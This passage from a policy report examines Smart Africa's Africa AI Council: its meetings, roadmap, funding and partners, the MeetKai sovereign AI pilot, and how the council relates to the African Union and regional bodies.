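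The members next met at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The purpose was to agree on strategic priorities, according to *MWC Barcelona Day 2* (Onyeagoro, 2026), which included the meeting in the news of Tuesday 3 March. In Wolfenden's summary, Smart Africa afterwards reported progress on coordinated policies, capacity building and partnerships. Neither report mentions a decision, a target or a date for the next step. The council had first met less than six weeks earlier, so much of this progress was probably the Secretariat's own work.

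The council's most productive meeting was in Geneva in July. Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Participates in Geneva in the Second Meeting* (2026) carried the ministry's statement of 8 July, which said the council had adopted a roadmap and an action plan for the next two years and installed six specialised committees. These are almost certainly the six working groups under another name, because the number matches and Africapreneurs was referring to six working groups by December. The ministry called the meeting "the actual launch of the council's work", which implies that it saw the earlier months as preparation. Nominations for the groups had closed almost ten months before the meeting.

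The council met in Geneva when governments and companies were already there for three events on digital policy. ITU (2026) gave the dates as 6 and 7 July for the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance and 7 to 10 July for the AI for Good summit, with the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum running all week. The Barcelona meeting also took place beside a large event. This timing saves members travel, but ministers have to fit the council in between other appointments. No report gives the length of either meeting.

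The ministry called Geneva the council's second meeting, but it was the third reported meeting. The ministry may have counted only the in-person meetings, Barcelona and Geneva. It had described the January video call as an "installation meeting", which an official might leave out of the numbering. Or it may have counted January and Geneva and left out Barcelona. Zerrouki was in Barcelona that week, but the ministry's statement about his visit concerned a different event, organised by the United Nations Development Programme and GSMA. Algerian Radio's *Algeria Takes Part in High‑Level Meeting on AI Governance in Telecommunications* (2026) reports his remarks at that event and does not mention the council. This slightly favours the second explanation, though he could have attended both the event and the council meeting. Either way, the numbering does not suggest that one of the three meetings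 never happened.

### The two-year roadmap

The Steering Committee asked for a plan for running the council (an "operational roadmap", according to The Star) in time for the 2025 Transform Africa Summit. It is unclear whether the Secretariat presented one there, but the council's members were discussing a roadmap in January 2026 and adopted one in July, 15 months after the request.

The Algerian ministry said the roadmap covers two years, but did not say what the roadmap or the action plan contains. Its statement appears to be the only public account of their adoption. If the two years began with the Geneva meeting, the work would run until mid-2028. Kenya holds an election in 2027, so the council may have to finish the plan with different ministers from those who adopted it.

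According to the ministry, the six committees will implement the pillars of the "African Strategy for Artificial Intelligence". This is probably the AU Continental AI Strategy, which the AU's Executive Council adopted in July 2024. Koné said in 2025 that the council's work needed to align with the AU's strategy. "Implement" is a strong word for committees of an advisory council. They could work out what a pillar would require and suggest who should do the work, but they have no schools to teach AI in and no regulator to enforce a standard.

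The Secretariat began comparing national AI strategies before the council had any members, and Koné described this work as part of the preparation for the council. He wanted countries to learn from each other's choices. He said Egypt's strategy leaned towards start-ups and the hubs that support them, while Nigeria's had a different emphasis. The comparison could help the working groups see where countries already agree, if the Secretariat has kept it up to date.

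### The AI Leaders Collective

The working groups can ask for outside help through the AI Leaders Collective, a programme Smart Africa announced on 1 December 2026. Smart Africa's partner in the programme is the Digital Impact Alliance, a non-profit that works on digital policy. The programme's aim is "to turn Africa's AI priorities into action", according to the title of the press release, which Africapreneurs summarised.

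The Collective will work in sprints, short periods in which a team concentrates on one task. Each sprint starts with one question from a working group's priorities. People who have dealt with the same problem elsewhere then explain what worked, what failed and why, so that African officials can adapt the lessons. Smart Africa expects the foreign participants to learn from African projects too.

A sprint would work best on a narrow question, such as how countries that share a supercomputer have divided its running costs. A few experienced people could answer that in weeks, and a working group could use their answers directly. A question like how Africa should pay for AI would be too broad.

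The two partners have worked together for six years through the Africa Data Leadership Initiative, a peer-learning network for policymakers, with support from the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa. Smart Africa says the Collective will support the working groups and is not another separate forum. That is a fair answer to the worry that African AI policy already has too many meetings, provided the groups are active enough to send it questions. Smart Africa gave no dates for the first sprints when it announced the programme.

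### An illustration: shared computing power

Smart Africa does not appear to have published a procedure for taking an idea from a working group to the Board. The path described here is an illustration. It uses an invented proposal for several African countries to jointly pay for computing power that researchers and start-ups in all of them could use.

The problem is real, and Koné is not alone in raising it. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* argues that Africa will not achieve its ambitions for governing AI without massive public and private investment in power, connectivity and computing.

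| Stage | What would happen | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure working group | It studies the options and drafts a proposal | The subject is documented; the proposal is invented |
| AI Leaders Collective | A sprint answers one practical question for the group | The format is documented; its use here is inferred |
| The council | The 15 members agree on a recommendation | The power to recommend is documented; the method of agreeing is not |
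| Steering Committee | It endorses the idea and gives the Secretariat instructions | Inferred from its decisions in April 2025 |
| Secretariat | It consults member states and writes a plan with costs | Inferred from the preparation of the council itself |
| Smart Africa Board | Heads of state and the other Board members approve the plan | Inferred from the Board's founding of the council |

The working group would have at least three options. Countries could build a shared data centre, rent space in existing ones or buy computing time together at a discount. Koné has pointed out that mobile operators in Africa already own data centres, which makes renting realistic. Shikoh Gitau of Qhala said at the Internet Governance Forum that researchers and start-ups cannot afford computing at the prices large businesses pay. She wanted governments and other organisations to invest in the early stages,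 with private companies paying for some of the facilities. The group would therefore need help from the investment group with funding and from the governance group with rules for data that crosses borders.

Joint buying is the option closest to what Smart Africa already does. In April 2025, according to CIO Africa, the Steering Committee reaffirmed a scheme to lower the price of internet connections for schools and health centres by combining member states' demand. Governments could buy computing time in a similar way, which would avoid an argument over which country gets the data centre.

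Once the group had a draft, the council would have to turn it into a recommendation. It is not known whether the members vote or seek consensus. A vote would let the majority overrule a minister whose country disliked the plan, but that minister could then decline to join. Consensus would take longer but might produce a plan that more countries would pay for.

The next stage, from the council to the Steering Committee, has a close precedent. At the same April 2025 meeting, the committee endorsed a five-year plan drawn up by another specialist body, the African Network of Cybersecurity Authorities. Company representatives could comment a second time at this stage. MTN, the South African telecoms group, has attended the committee. Its chief executive, Ralph Mupita, told policymakers in Barcelona that digital sovereignty has its place but that they should keep to openness and common standards,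 Onyeagoro reported. He might well oppose a plan that limited the shared computers to African suppliers.

Two cases suggest that the Board would act last. The Board founded the council about seven months after the Steering Committee had endorsed it. The committee also approved a "soft launch" for a network of digital health leaders in April 2025 and left the official launch for a summit under the Board's leadership. However, both cases concern new bodies. An expensive recommendation could take a different route, and a small one might never need to go to heads of state.

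The Board meets roughly once a year, so a plan that just missed a meeting could wait many months, while computing prices and the available processors would change. The Secretariat could reduce this problem by asking the Board to approve a budget and a purpose, and leaving the choice of equipment until later. Each participating government would still have to find its share of the money.

Some questions might not follow this path. Koné planned to take the comparison of national AI strategies to Smart Africa's Council of ICT Ministers and then to the regulators. That route seems better for matters such as common data rules, which regulators would have to apply and which don't require anyone to build anything.

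### What is public and what is not

By early December 2026, Smart Africa had published the council's mandate, the names of its 15 members and the definitions of the six areas. The dates and general subjects of the three meetings are also public, largely through the Algerian ministry and the trade press. The texts of the roadmap and action plan do not appear to be public, nor do any minutes, decision-making rules or formal recommendations.

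Some privacy is reasonable, since ministers may speak more frankly if their remarks are confidential, and a government about to buy computing power should not tell suppliers the most it would pay. Neither reason applies to the roadmap's goals and deadlines. Unless these are published, nobody outside the council can tell in 2027 whether it is on schedule, and a government that was absent from Geneva has little information to plan with.

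Africapreneurs expects the results of the first sprints to be easier to follow than broad declarations, because each sprint begins with a concrete question. That will be true only if Smart Africa publishes the questions and the answers.

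## Who pays for the council and who supplies its projects

Smart Africa does not appear to have published a budget for the council, so it is unclear who pays for its meetings and working groups. The Gates Foundation helped pay for the early planning through a Kenyan company. In March 2026, Smart Africa announced that the council would oversee a trial of national AI systems in five countries, with an American supplier.

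### Who was to run the council's office

When Smart Africa announced the council in February 2025, it named two partners to help write the council's strategy and set up an office to run it, as Benamara reported. The partners were Qhala, the Nairobi company that Shikoh Gitau heads, and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), the technology policy centre that hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa with Rwanda's ICT ministry. Qhala has also contributed to Kenya's and Nigeria's national AI strategies, according to The Star.

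In May 2025 Brookings named a third partner, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington whose Africa Program tracks technology policy across the continent. By September 2025 Carnegie had counted 12 published national AI strategies and three national AI policies (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Koné's figure of 18 or 19 probably included countries that were still writing theirs.

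Brookings seems to be the only source for the Carnegie Endowment's part in the council. Carnegie Mellon University, a separate institution with a similar name, supported a research meeting that Qhala hosted at the Kigali summit, according to TechArena's sponsored article *Global AI Summit Launches Africa’s AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund*. There is no evidence that Brookings confused the two.

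It is also unclear whether the partners set up a separate office. Smart Africa's staff presented the outcomes of the Barcelona meeting, so the Secretariat probably does at least some of the work.

### The Gates Foundation's money

By February 2025, Qhala had raised start-up funding from the Gates Foundation to help Smart Africa write the council's strategic plan. Neither Qhala nor the foundation appears to have published the amount.

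The Gates Foundation's published list of grants includes two to the Qhala Trust in Nairobi. *Qhala Trust* (2024) records $305,583 for research into the smartphone needs of women on low incomes. *Qhala Trust* (2026) records $50,000 for one month's work on national coordination of AI projects in African countries. Neither is clearly the start-up money, because the 2024 grant was for another subject and the 2026 grant came a year after the council's announcement. The start-up money may have been part of Catalyzing Africa's AI Leadership, a Gates-supported project that also produced one of Qhala's reports.

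C4IR has a much larger grant from the same donor, the Gates Foundation, but it is for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which C4IR hosts, and not for the council. Devex's *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa* reported that the foundation and Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, signed a three-year, $7.5 million agreement at the Kigali summit in April 2025 for the hub, which is meant to help AI projects expand. The foundation's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) lists a commitment of $7,374,838 over 34 months.

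The foundation therefore supports AI work at both of the partners that Smart Africa named in February 2025, and its Africa director, Paulin Basinga, sits on the council those partners helped to plan. The foundation has stayed involved since the council began. In Clarke's 2026 interview, *Gates Foundation Deepens Africa Commitment, Betting on Local Institutions and AI*, Basinga described work with Smart Africa on a coordinated AI policy framework. A single large donor can get planning started before governments have agreed on who should pay. But outsiders cannot judge how much the council depends on the foundation until someone publishes the funding amounts.

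### What Qhala promised and what has appeared

In February 2025, Qhala was already working on three things that Smart Africa expected to help the council: a toolkit for governing AI, an index of AI talent and a plan for a pan-African research centre. Qhala has published the toolkit and the index.

Gitau said the toolkit came out in April 2025, according to captions from the Internet Governance Forum. It helps officials decide whether their country needs a short set of principles, a policy framework or a full AI strategy, and then write it. She said some central African countries were still writing general digital strategies.

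The talent index ranks 54 countries by how well they train, keep and employ AI specialists. It covers digital skills, data and infrastructure, and government readiness. Qhala launched it at the Kigali summit, according to *Building Brilliance Under Constraits*, Qubit Hub's notice for an online seminar. South Africa came first with 52.15, followed by Tunisia and Egypt with 51.80 each and Kenya with 49.70, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Kenya Ranks 4th in Africa for AI Talent Readiness 2025*. Less than two and a half points separate first place from fourth, so the order at the top means little. A government would learn more from its scores in each area, which show where it is weakest.

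Qhala does not appear to have published the plan for the research centre. TechArena (2026) reported in May that Qhala and three technology companies had launched Qubit Hub, a research laboratory in Kenya. Amini AI supplies data and computing systems, Angani local cloud services, and iXAfrica the data centre. The laboratory would do some of what a pan-African centre might do, but its founders did not present it as the one Qhala had promised.

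Qhala produced the toolkit and the index before the council had any members, so neither is a result of the council's work. The council can still use both.

### The Africa Declaration

Qhala, Smart Africa and C4IR also organised the drafting of the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, with support from the Gates Foundation. Ministers and officials signed it in Kigali on 4 April 2025. The full text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 54 signatories: 52 countries, the AU and Smart Africa. Of the AU's 55 members, only the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic are missing from the list. Egypt and South Africa, which have no minister on the council, signed.

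The declaration has the same six main subjects as the council's later working groups. The Steering Committee's list from that week left out investment, so Smart Africa may have taken the sixth group, on investment, from the declaration.

The governments promised regional data centres with powerful computers, joined by a fast continental network, and affordable access for universities and start-ups. They also promised more doctoral training in AI and shared African datasets in health, farming, education and climate. They committed to an "Africa-first" approach to public purchasing and wanted to use the African Continental Free Trade Area to help companies sell across borders.

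These promises have no deadlines, and no government faces a penalty for breaking them. A commentary in CIO Africa praised the choice of subjects but called the document "very, very fluffy in parts". Much of the document is vague about who should act. For example, the signatories promise that "we shall" build regional data centres, but don't say which countries would host them or pay for the electricity.

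The declaration's signatories also endorsed the council, under the leadership of the Steering Committee, in the same week that the committee endorsed it. Brookings was therefore right to say that the summit had endorsed the council.

They also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel, in which AI experts from Africa and the diaspora would give policymakers evidence on the risks, opportunities and economic effects of AI. More than 100 researchers had backed the idea at Qhala's meeting during the summit, according to TechArena. Such a panel would be useful to the council, which has few researchers of its own. In mid-2025 Gitau described a panel that Qhala was setting up with Smart Africa's support to help governments draft AI policies. This was probably the same panel, though its name does not appear in the captions. Smart Africa does not appear to have announced the panel's members or any findings.

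### The $60 billion fund

The declaration's best-known promise is that "a $60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established", with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. The fund would pay for computing infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. The declaration does not state who would set up the fund or how much each contributor would give.

The $60 billion is therefore a target. There is no public sign that a named government, bank or donor has pledged a specific sum, or that the fund has received any money. In January 2026, News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* described the fund as "largely on paper", without a funding formula or a public timetable. Someone may have contributed since then, but the first large payment into such a prominent fund would probably have made news.

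News Ghana attributes part of the difficulty in financing the AI fund to existing debt and infrastructure needs. Public debt in Africa averaged 66% of economic output in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. The continent also falls $68 billion to $100 billion short each year on ordinary infrastructure such as power and roads. The AI fund's full target is smaller than one year's shortfall. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful in May 2025, saying that the fund had at least been costed.

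The declaration does not support News Ghana's description of the council as the body meant to oversee the fund. It deals with the fund and the council in separate parts, and gives the council no power to raise, hold or spend the money. The article is unreliable on other points too. It calls the council's structure unclear two months after Smart Africa had named the members, and it counts the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the signatories. The council could still advise on the fund's design, since its investment working group covers funding mechanisms.

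The African Development Bank announced a separate plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February 2026. The bank hopes to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 (Developing Telecoms, 2026). The table compares the sums that reports about the council and its partners mention most often.

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Target; no pledge or payment known |
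| African Development Bank initiative | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Target |
| Gates Foundation grant to C4IR | $7,374,838 over 34 months | Committed, for the Rwandan hub |
| Gates Foundation grant to the Qhala Trust, 2026 | $50,000 for one month | Committed, for AI coordination; the council is not named |
| Start-up funding for the council's plan | Not published | Raised by February 2025 |

### The MeetKai pilot

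In early March 2026, at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, Koné and James Kaplan, the chief executive of MeetKai, announced a pilot project in five African countries. MeetKai is a Los Angeles company that sells AI systems to governments. The company was to help each country set up a "sovereign AI stack", meaning computers, software and data that the country would control. The systems would work in African languages and support public services in health, education and farming.

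Accounts of the council's role in the pilot differ. Benamara (2026), in *Smart Africa and MeetKai Launch Five-Country Sovereign AI Pilot at MWC2026*, wrote that the pilot would run "under the Africa AI Council framework". We Are Tech Africa (2026) called this supervision, and Koné wrote on social media that the pilot would work "through" the council. Supervision would normally let the council inspect the work and ask for changes, but it is unclear which members would do this or how often MeetKai would report to them. The council was poorly prepared for the task in March, since it did not install its expert groups or adopt a work plan until July.

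The partners planned to name the five countries "in the coming weeks". They do not appear to have done so, and there seem to be no reports that work has begun. Talks may be continuing in private, or governments may have wanted different terms. Neither partner appears to have announced a price or said who would pay.

MeetKai's five-country project could be confused with ATLAS Umoja AI, a separate project that the mobile operators' association GSMA and the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo launched in July 2026. *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as an effort to extend Nigeria's approach to building language models. MeetKai's five countries are not known to be the same ones.

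On 9 April 2026, a month after Barcelona, MeetKai announced a very similar five-country pilot for the Arab world with an intergovernmental technology body, AICTO (2026). The two announcements share much of their wording, so the African pilot was probably a standard product that MeetKai would adapt, rather than a design that originated with the council. A standard product can still be good and may be cheaper, but the council would need to check that it suits each country's languages and public services.

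Smart Africa has other outside suppliers besides MeetKai. In February 2026 it signed an agreement with Wadhwani AI Global to plan pilot projects that draw on Indian experience with AI in public services, according to TechAfrica News (2026). The Gates Foundation's *Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence Foundation* (2025) lists a $500,000 grant for adapting Indian AI to African needs, but nothing connects that grant to the Smart Africa agreement. Biometric Update reported that Smart Africa's deals in Conakry in November 2025 involved Visa, Orange, Microsoft and Google. Orange, Microsoft and Google each have an employee on the council.

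### Who would control each layer

The partners promised each country control over its data, its models and their deployment, according to Developing Telecoms (2026). The Arab announcement adds infrastructure to that list. A working system also needs electricity, processors and software that connects everything. The table describes the layers of a national AI system in general. Its last column is an inference, because no contract for the pilot is public.

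| Layer | What it is | Who would probably control it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The building, power supply and network connection | A government or a local data-centre company |
| Processors | The chips that train and run models | The local owner, but foreign companies design them and can stop selling more |
| Platform | The software for running models and building services | MeetKai, which supplies its MKA1 system, unless the contract gives the country rights to the code |
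| Model | The trained system that produces answers | Whoever holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and may change them |
| Data | Public records, recordings and users' questions | The country, if it alone holds the storage and the encryption keys |
| Applications | Services such as a health adviser or a tax assistant | Ministries, if their own staff can alter or replace them |

The model is the hardest layer to judge. One of MeetKai's specialities is post-training, which means taking a model already trained on a large amount of text and adapting it to new languages or tasks. This costs far less than training a model from nothing, and suits languages with few written texts. But the country relies on the maker of the original model as well as on MeetKai. If that maker has released the weights under a permanent licence, the country can keep its copy and hire another company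 to improve it. If MeetKai only rents out access, the country has much less control, even when the computers are in its own capital. The partners do not appear to have said which arrangement they plan to use.

### Does local hosting make AI sovereign?

Local hosting has benefits. If a health ministry runs an advice service on computers in its own country, patients' questions need not go abroad, a broken undersea cable would not cut off domestic users, and local courts and regulators can inspect the equipment. We Are Tech Africa reports that the MKA1 system is meant to reduce reliance on foreign cloud companies, and local hosting could do that.

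The ministry would still depend on MeetKai for repairs, security updates and improvements. It might have to accept a higher price when the contract ended, because moving to another supplier would mean rebuilding its services and retraining its staff. MeetKai could also go out of business or drop the product. As an American company, it has to obey US law, including the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. This legal risk is much smaller if MeetKai's staff cannot reach the data.

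Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, described a similar problem at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. She said some North African countries had built data centres and moved their data into them, but then hired an outside company to run them. That company could become very hard to replace. She argued that countries need "meaningful control", not just formal control.

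To keep its services running if MeetKai left, the country would need its own copy of the model weights, the right to use and alter the software, its data in a format that other systems can read, and local engineers who know how everything works. The council could turn these conditions into a template contract for all five countries, which would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together.

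Part of the disagreement is about what "sovereign" means. Brookings lists several meanings, including control over how AI is developed, control over data and a country's consent to adopting AI at all. It proposes that Africa build more expertise of its own while continuing to cooperate with others. By that standard, the pilot's training for local engineers would matter as much as the location of the servers. MeetKai's plan may satisfy a government that mainly wants to keep its records at home, but it would not satisfy one that wanted to build and change models without foreign help.

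The choice of MeetKai also seems at odds with the declaration's "Africa-first" promise. That promise concerns procurement, and no government is known to have bought anything, so it may not cover this pilot. But Smart Africa signed the declaration, and if it looked for an African supplier and found none able to do the work, it could say so.

### Four governments on their own dependence

Since January 2025, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya, three of Africa's largest economies, have all issued draft AI policies that describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat to their security and sovereignty. South Africa made the same point in a draft that it published and then withdrew in April 2026, because AI tools used in writing it had invented some of the references.

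The four countries depend mainly on Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta for infrastructure. Africa has about 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. African companies are adding capacity, usually with foreign technology. Cassava, the company of the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, opened a large AI computing centre in South Africa with Nvidia in March 2026. iXAfrica, the data-centre partner in Qubit Hub, is working with the American company Oracle on a public cloud service in Kenya.

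Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, says digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains". She recommends tighter control of sensitive data, better rules for public purchasing, investment in local skills and clear responsibilities for foreign suppliers. A well-written contract with MeetKai could include most of these. Some governments are choosing to store data at home and have it processed abroad, which costs less than a full national system but gives them less control than the pilot is meant to provide.

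Researchers also disagree about how much governments should spend on national systems. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center argues for public investment and says that 2,000 AI processors could support only "a handful" of significant projects on a continent of more than 1.5 billion people. By comparison, India's national programme grew from 10,000 processors to 38,000, and Meta installed about 350,000 in 2024 alone. The Center for Global Development is more cautious. It does not oppose sovereign AI, but suggests that governments also look at cheaper projects with quicker results, such as chatbots that work by text message on basic phones. Where the model runs would matter little to a farmer using such a chatbot, but more to a government that had to protect her data or keep the service going after a dispute with the supplier.

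Sharing the cost between countries could make larger systems affordable, but Hilda Barasa, who also works at the Tony Blair Institute, warns that governments often underestimate how hard it is to coordinate. She favours a regional approach because no single country has enough work to keep a large computing centre busy. Yet each government has a reason to make its own deal with a foreign company, and African countries compete for the same investors. Kenya negotiated alone with Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, over a planned $1 billion data centre. The project stalled after the government would not commit to buying as much computing as the companies wanted. Several governments could have shared that commitment if they had trusted each other enough to sign it together.

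## The council's place beside the African Union and other African bodies

Several African bodies now advise governments on AI, and the council does not formally outrank any of them. The African Union (AU) adopted its own AI strategy more than a year before Smart Africa's Board established the council. Smart Africa has close ties to the AU, but the AU does not appear to have given the council a mandate.

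### Treaty powers and voluntary membership

The AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, binds every member. The AU Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state, can instruct the AU Commission, adopt treaties for members to ratify, and impose sanctions on a state that does not comply with its decisions. Smart Africa has no comparable powers. Governments join by choice, and a member does not have to act on a Board decision it dislikes. Companies also have seats on Smart Africa's Board, whereas only states vote in the Assembly.

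This difference matters most when a policy needs the force of law. The AU's Malabo Convention, for example, is a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, and countries that ratify it must bring their laws into line with it. The council could recommend that more countries ratify it, but could not write a binding agreement of its own.

For most AI policy, the gap is smaller than it looks. The AU has used sanctions mainly against governments that seized power or fell behind on their contributions, and there is no sign that it has punished one for neglecting a digital strategy. Member states also fund only 24% of the AU's programme budget, against a target of 75%, according to the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026). Much of its practical work therefore presumably depends on outside partners, as the council's early planning did.

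A looser structure can also be quicker. Smart Africa could announce the MeetKai pilot for five countries without asking 55 governments to agree, but such a project commits only the countries that sign up for it.

### The AU Continental AI Strategy

The AU's Executive Council, in which ministers represent every member state, adopted the AU Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy is a policy framework rather than a treaty. It aims to use AI for Africa's development while limiting its harms, in line with Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term plan for the continent.

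The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas: the benefits of AI in fields such as farming, education and health; its risks; the capabilities that countries need, from electricity to trained staff; cooperation within and beyond Africa; and investment. Fifteen more specific action areas follow from these. Eight of them fairly closely match one of the council's six working groups.

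| Council working group | Closest action areas in the AU strategy |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Datasets and computing platforms |
| Data | Datasets and computing platforms |
| Talent | AI skills and talent |
| Market | Use of AI by private companies; AI start-ups |
| Investment | Public and private investment |
| Governance | Governance and regulation; ethical principles; technical standards |

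The remaining seven are AI in public services, AI in priority sectors, reliable information and media literacy, research, cooperation between African countries, participation in global AI governance, and partnerships with other regions. None of these is the main subject of a working group. In July 2026, Algeria's telecommunications ministry said that the council's committees would implement the strategy's pillars. It can have meant only part of the strategy, unless the committees' work has widened since Smart Africa defined it.

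The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members were to set up governance arrangements, write national strategies, train officials and start raising money. The AU plans a review in 2027 and a second phase from 2028, when the main projects begin. The council's two-year roadmap would cover the review and the start of the second phase. The working groups could give the reviewers evidence of what has held countries back, if the AU asked for it.

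Many organisations share the work of carrying out the AU's strategy. The AU Commission has to write a five-year implementation plan, raise money and make an inventory of African centres that work on AI. The regional economic communities, blocs of neighbouring states such as the East African Community, should encourage investment and bring their members together. The AU also wants companies to invest in African datasets and skills. But national governments have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for the strategy and are to carry it out through their own national strategies.

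In 2024 the AU counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The Carnegie Endowment counted 12 by September 2025, though the two may have used different definitions. The council contributed little to any increase, since it did not yet have any members.

The AU also planned to create an AI advisory board by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have given the council that role, though the council would be an obvious candidate because it has ministers and technical experts whom the AU Commission helped to choose. The plan came seven months before the first announcement of the council. A separate AU board would presumably answer to AU bodies, while the council works under Smart Africa's Steering Committee.

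### People and offices in common

Smart Africa had a small part in the AU strategy from the beginning. The AU thanked Olivier Gakwaya, a Smart Africa staff member, for his contribution, along with staff from the UN Economic Commission for Africa and the East African Community.

The AU's Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, currently Lerato Mataboge, sits on Smart Africa's Board and Steering Committee and is the closest link between the two organisations. Her office led the preparation of the AU strategy. She can warn the Steering Committee when a recommendation from the council conflicts with the AU's plans, and she can take a good one to the AU. The AU's ministers or heads of state would still have to adopt it before it became AU policy.

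Mataboge also deals directly with Google, one of the companies on the council. On 17 February 2026 she signed an agreement with Google on AI and digital skills (African Union, 2026). Google can therefore reach the AU without relying on Alex Okosi's seat on the council. Members from smaller organisations, such as Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, probably gain more from the access a seat brings.

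Six of the seven governments with a minister on the council also help to oversee the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, which is writing guidelines on responsible AI. The agency answers to a committee of heads of state, whose members in 2026 include the leaders of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Togo and Zimbabwe. The seventh government, Rwanda's, is not represented on the committee. The other six could keep the guidelines and the council's advice compatible if their presidents' offices and ICT ministries talk to each other.

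In Kigali in April 2025, the AU also signed the Africa Declaration, which endorsed the council. This is probably the closest the AU has come to formally recognising it. But a signature on a summit declaration carries less weight than an Assembly decision, and it gives the council no task within the AU. The Assembly's endorsement of the Smart Africa Manifesto in 2014 is even weaker support, since it came 11 years before the council.

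### What the AU decided in 2026

The AU made several decisions about AI in the first months after Smart Africa named the council's members. At its meeting in Addis Ababa on 14 and 15 February 2026, the Assembly asked the AU Commission to write a roadmap for AI and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). The roadmap is to cover skills, data governance, computing and uses of AI in the public interest. The council has working groups on the first three.

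In the same decision, the Assembly turned the AI for Africa Conference, which South Africa had hosted in Cape Town in 2025, into a yearly event. It also encouraged African governments to work with the United Arab Emirates on a $1 billion programme for AI in Africa. The decision's section on AI assigns roles to the AU Commission, member states and regional economic communities, but does not mention Smart Africa or the council.

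In a separate decision, the Assembly recognised the High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET) as "a key AU advisory mechanism" on new technologies. APET's subjects include AI, genomics and nanotechnology. AUDA-NEPAD and the AU Commission jointly run its secretariat, and the Assembly told them to help governments with regulation and technical guidance, which is close to what the council's governance group would do. If the AU had wanted the council as its main adviser on AI, this decision would have been a natural place to say so.

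The Assembly also made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. AU champions promote a subject among other heads of state. Ethiopia has no minister on the council, so Abiy promotes AI on behalf of the AU while Kagame does so through Smart Africa. It is unclear whether or how the two men coordinate.

On 16 April, ministers on the AU Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, met to discuss AI. They asked the AU Commission to speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI, which would pay for infrastructure and start-ups, and to look into an African centre of excellence. They also encouraged national AI centres to form a network. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) acknowledges earlier AI conferences in Algiers and Addis Ababa, but does not mention the previous year's Kigali summit or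 the Africa AI Council. Ethiopia chaired the meeting, which may partly explain why the Addis Ababa conference was included.

In that discussion, Noureddine Ouadah, Algeria's minister for the knowledge economy and start-ups, called for an integrated continental framework for governing AI, according to Algeria Press Service's *AU Peace, Security Council* (2026). His colleague Sid Ali Zerrouki had by then been on the Africa AI Council for five months. Algeria evidently thinks the continent still lacks such a framework and is working for one through both the AU and Smart Africa.

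The Peace and Security Council has its own advisers, the AU Advisory Group on AI, who study how AI affects conflict, elections, cybersecurity and military operations. The group's chair, Samson Itodo, briefed the April meeting. Its members represent Africa's regions, AU departments, the UN and think tanks. The group serves a four-year term, which the AU Commission can renew, and reports every six months, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*. Smart Africa has announced no comparable reporting duty for the Africa AI Council.

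None of this amounts to a rejection, since the AU may see no need to name a body that its own Commission helped set up. But if a government asks why it should follow the council's advice rather than APET's, Smart Africa cannot cite an AU mandate.

### Other bodies in the same field

The UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) has 54 member states. On 1 July 2026, a week before the council's meeting in Geneva, it presented the Africa 2035 Digital Implementation Roadmap for governments and partners to review. The roadmap is meant to connect existing AU policies on digital technology, data and AI, and to carry out two UN agreements on digital development. It also proposes common indicators so that countries' progress reports are comparable. ECA cannot make governments follow the roadmap. Smart Africa already works with ECA through the Africa Data Leadership Initiative.

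The East African Community (EAC) has gone further on AI than most regional blocs. Its eight members are Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Rwanda, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. On 1 April 2026, ministers for science, ICT, education and EAC affairs adopted a declaration on AI in Kigali, as Benamara reported in *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development* (2026). The members agreed to set up a regional AI fund with public and private money. They also promised to build AI for languages such as Kiswahili, train it on East African data and store that data in the region, according to Kampala Post's *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty*.

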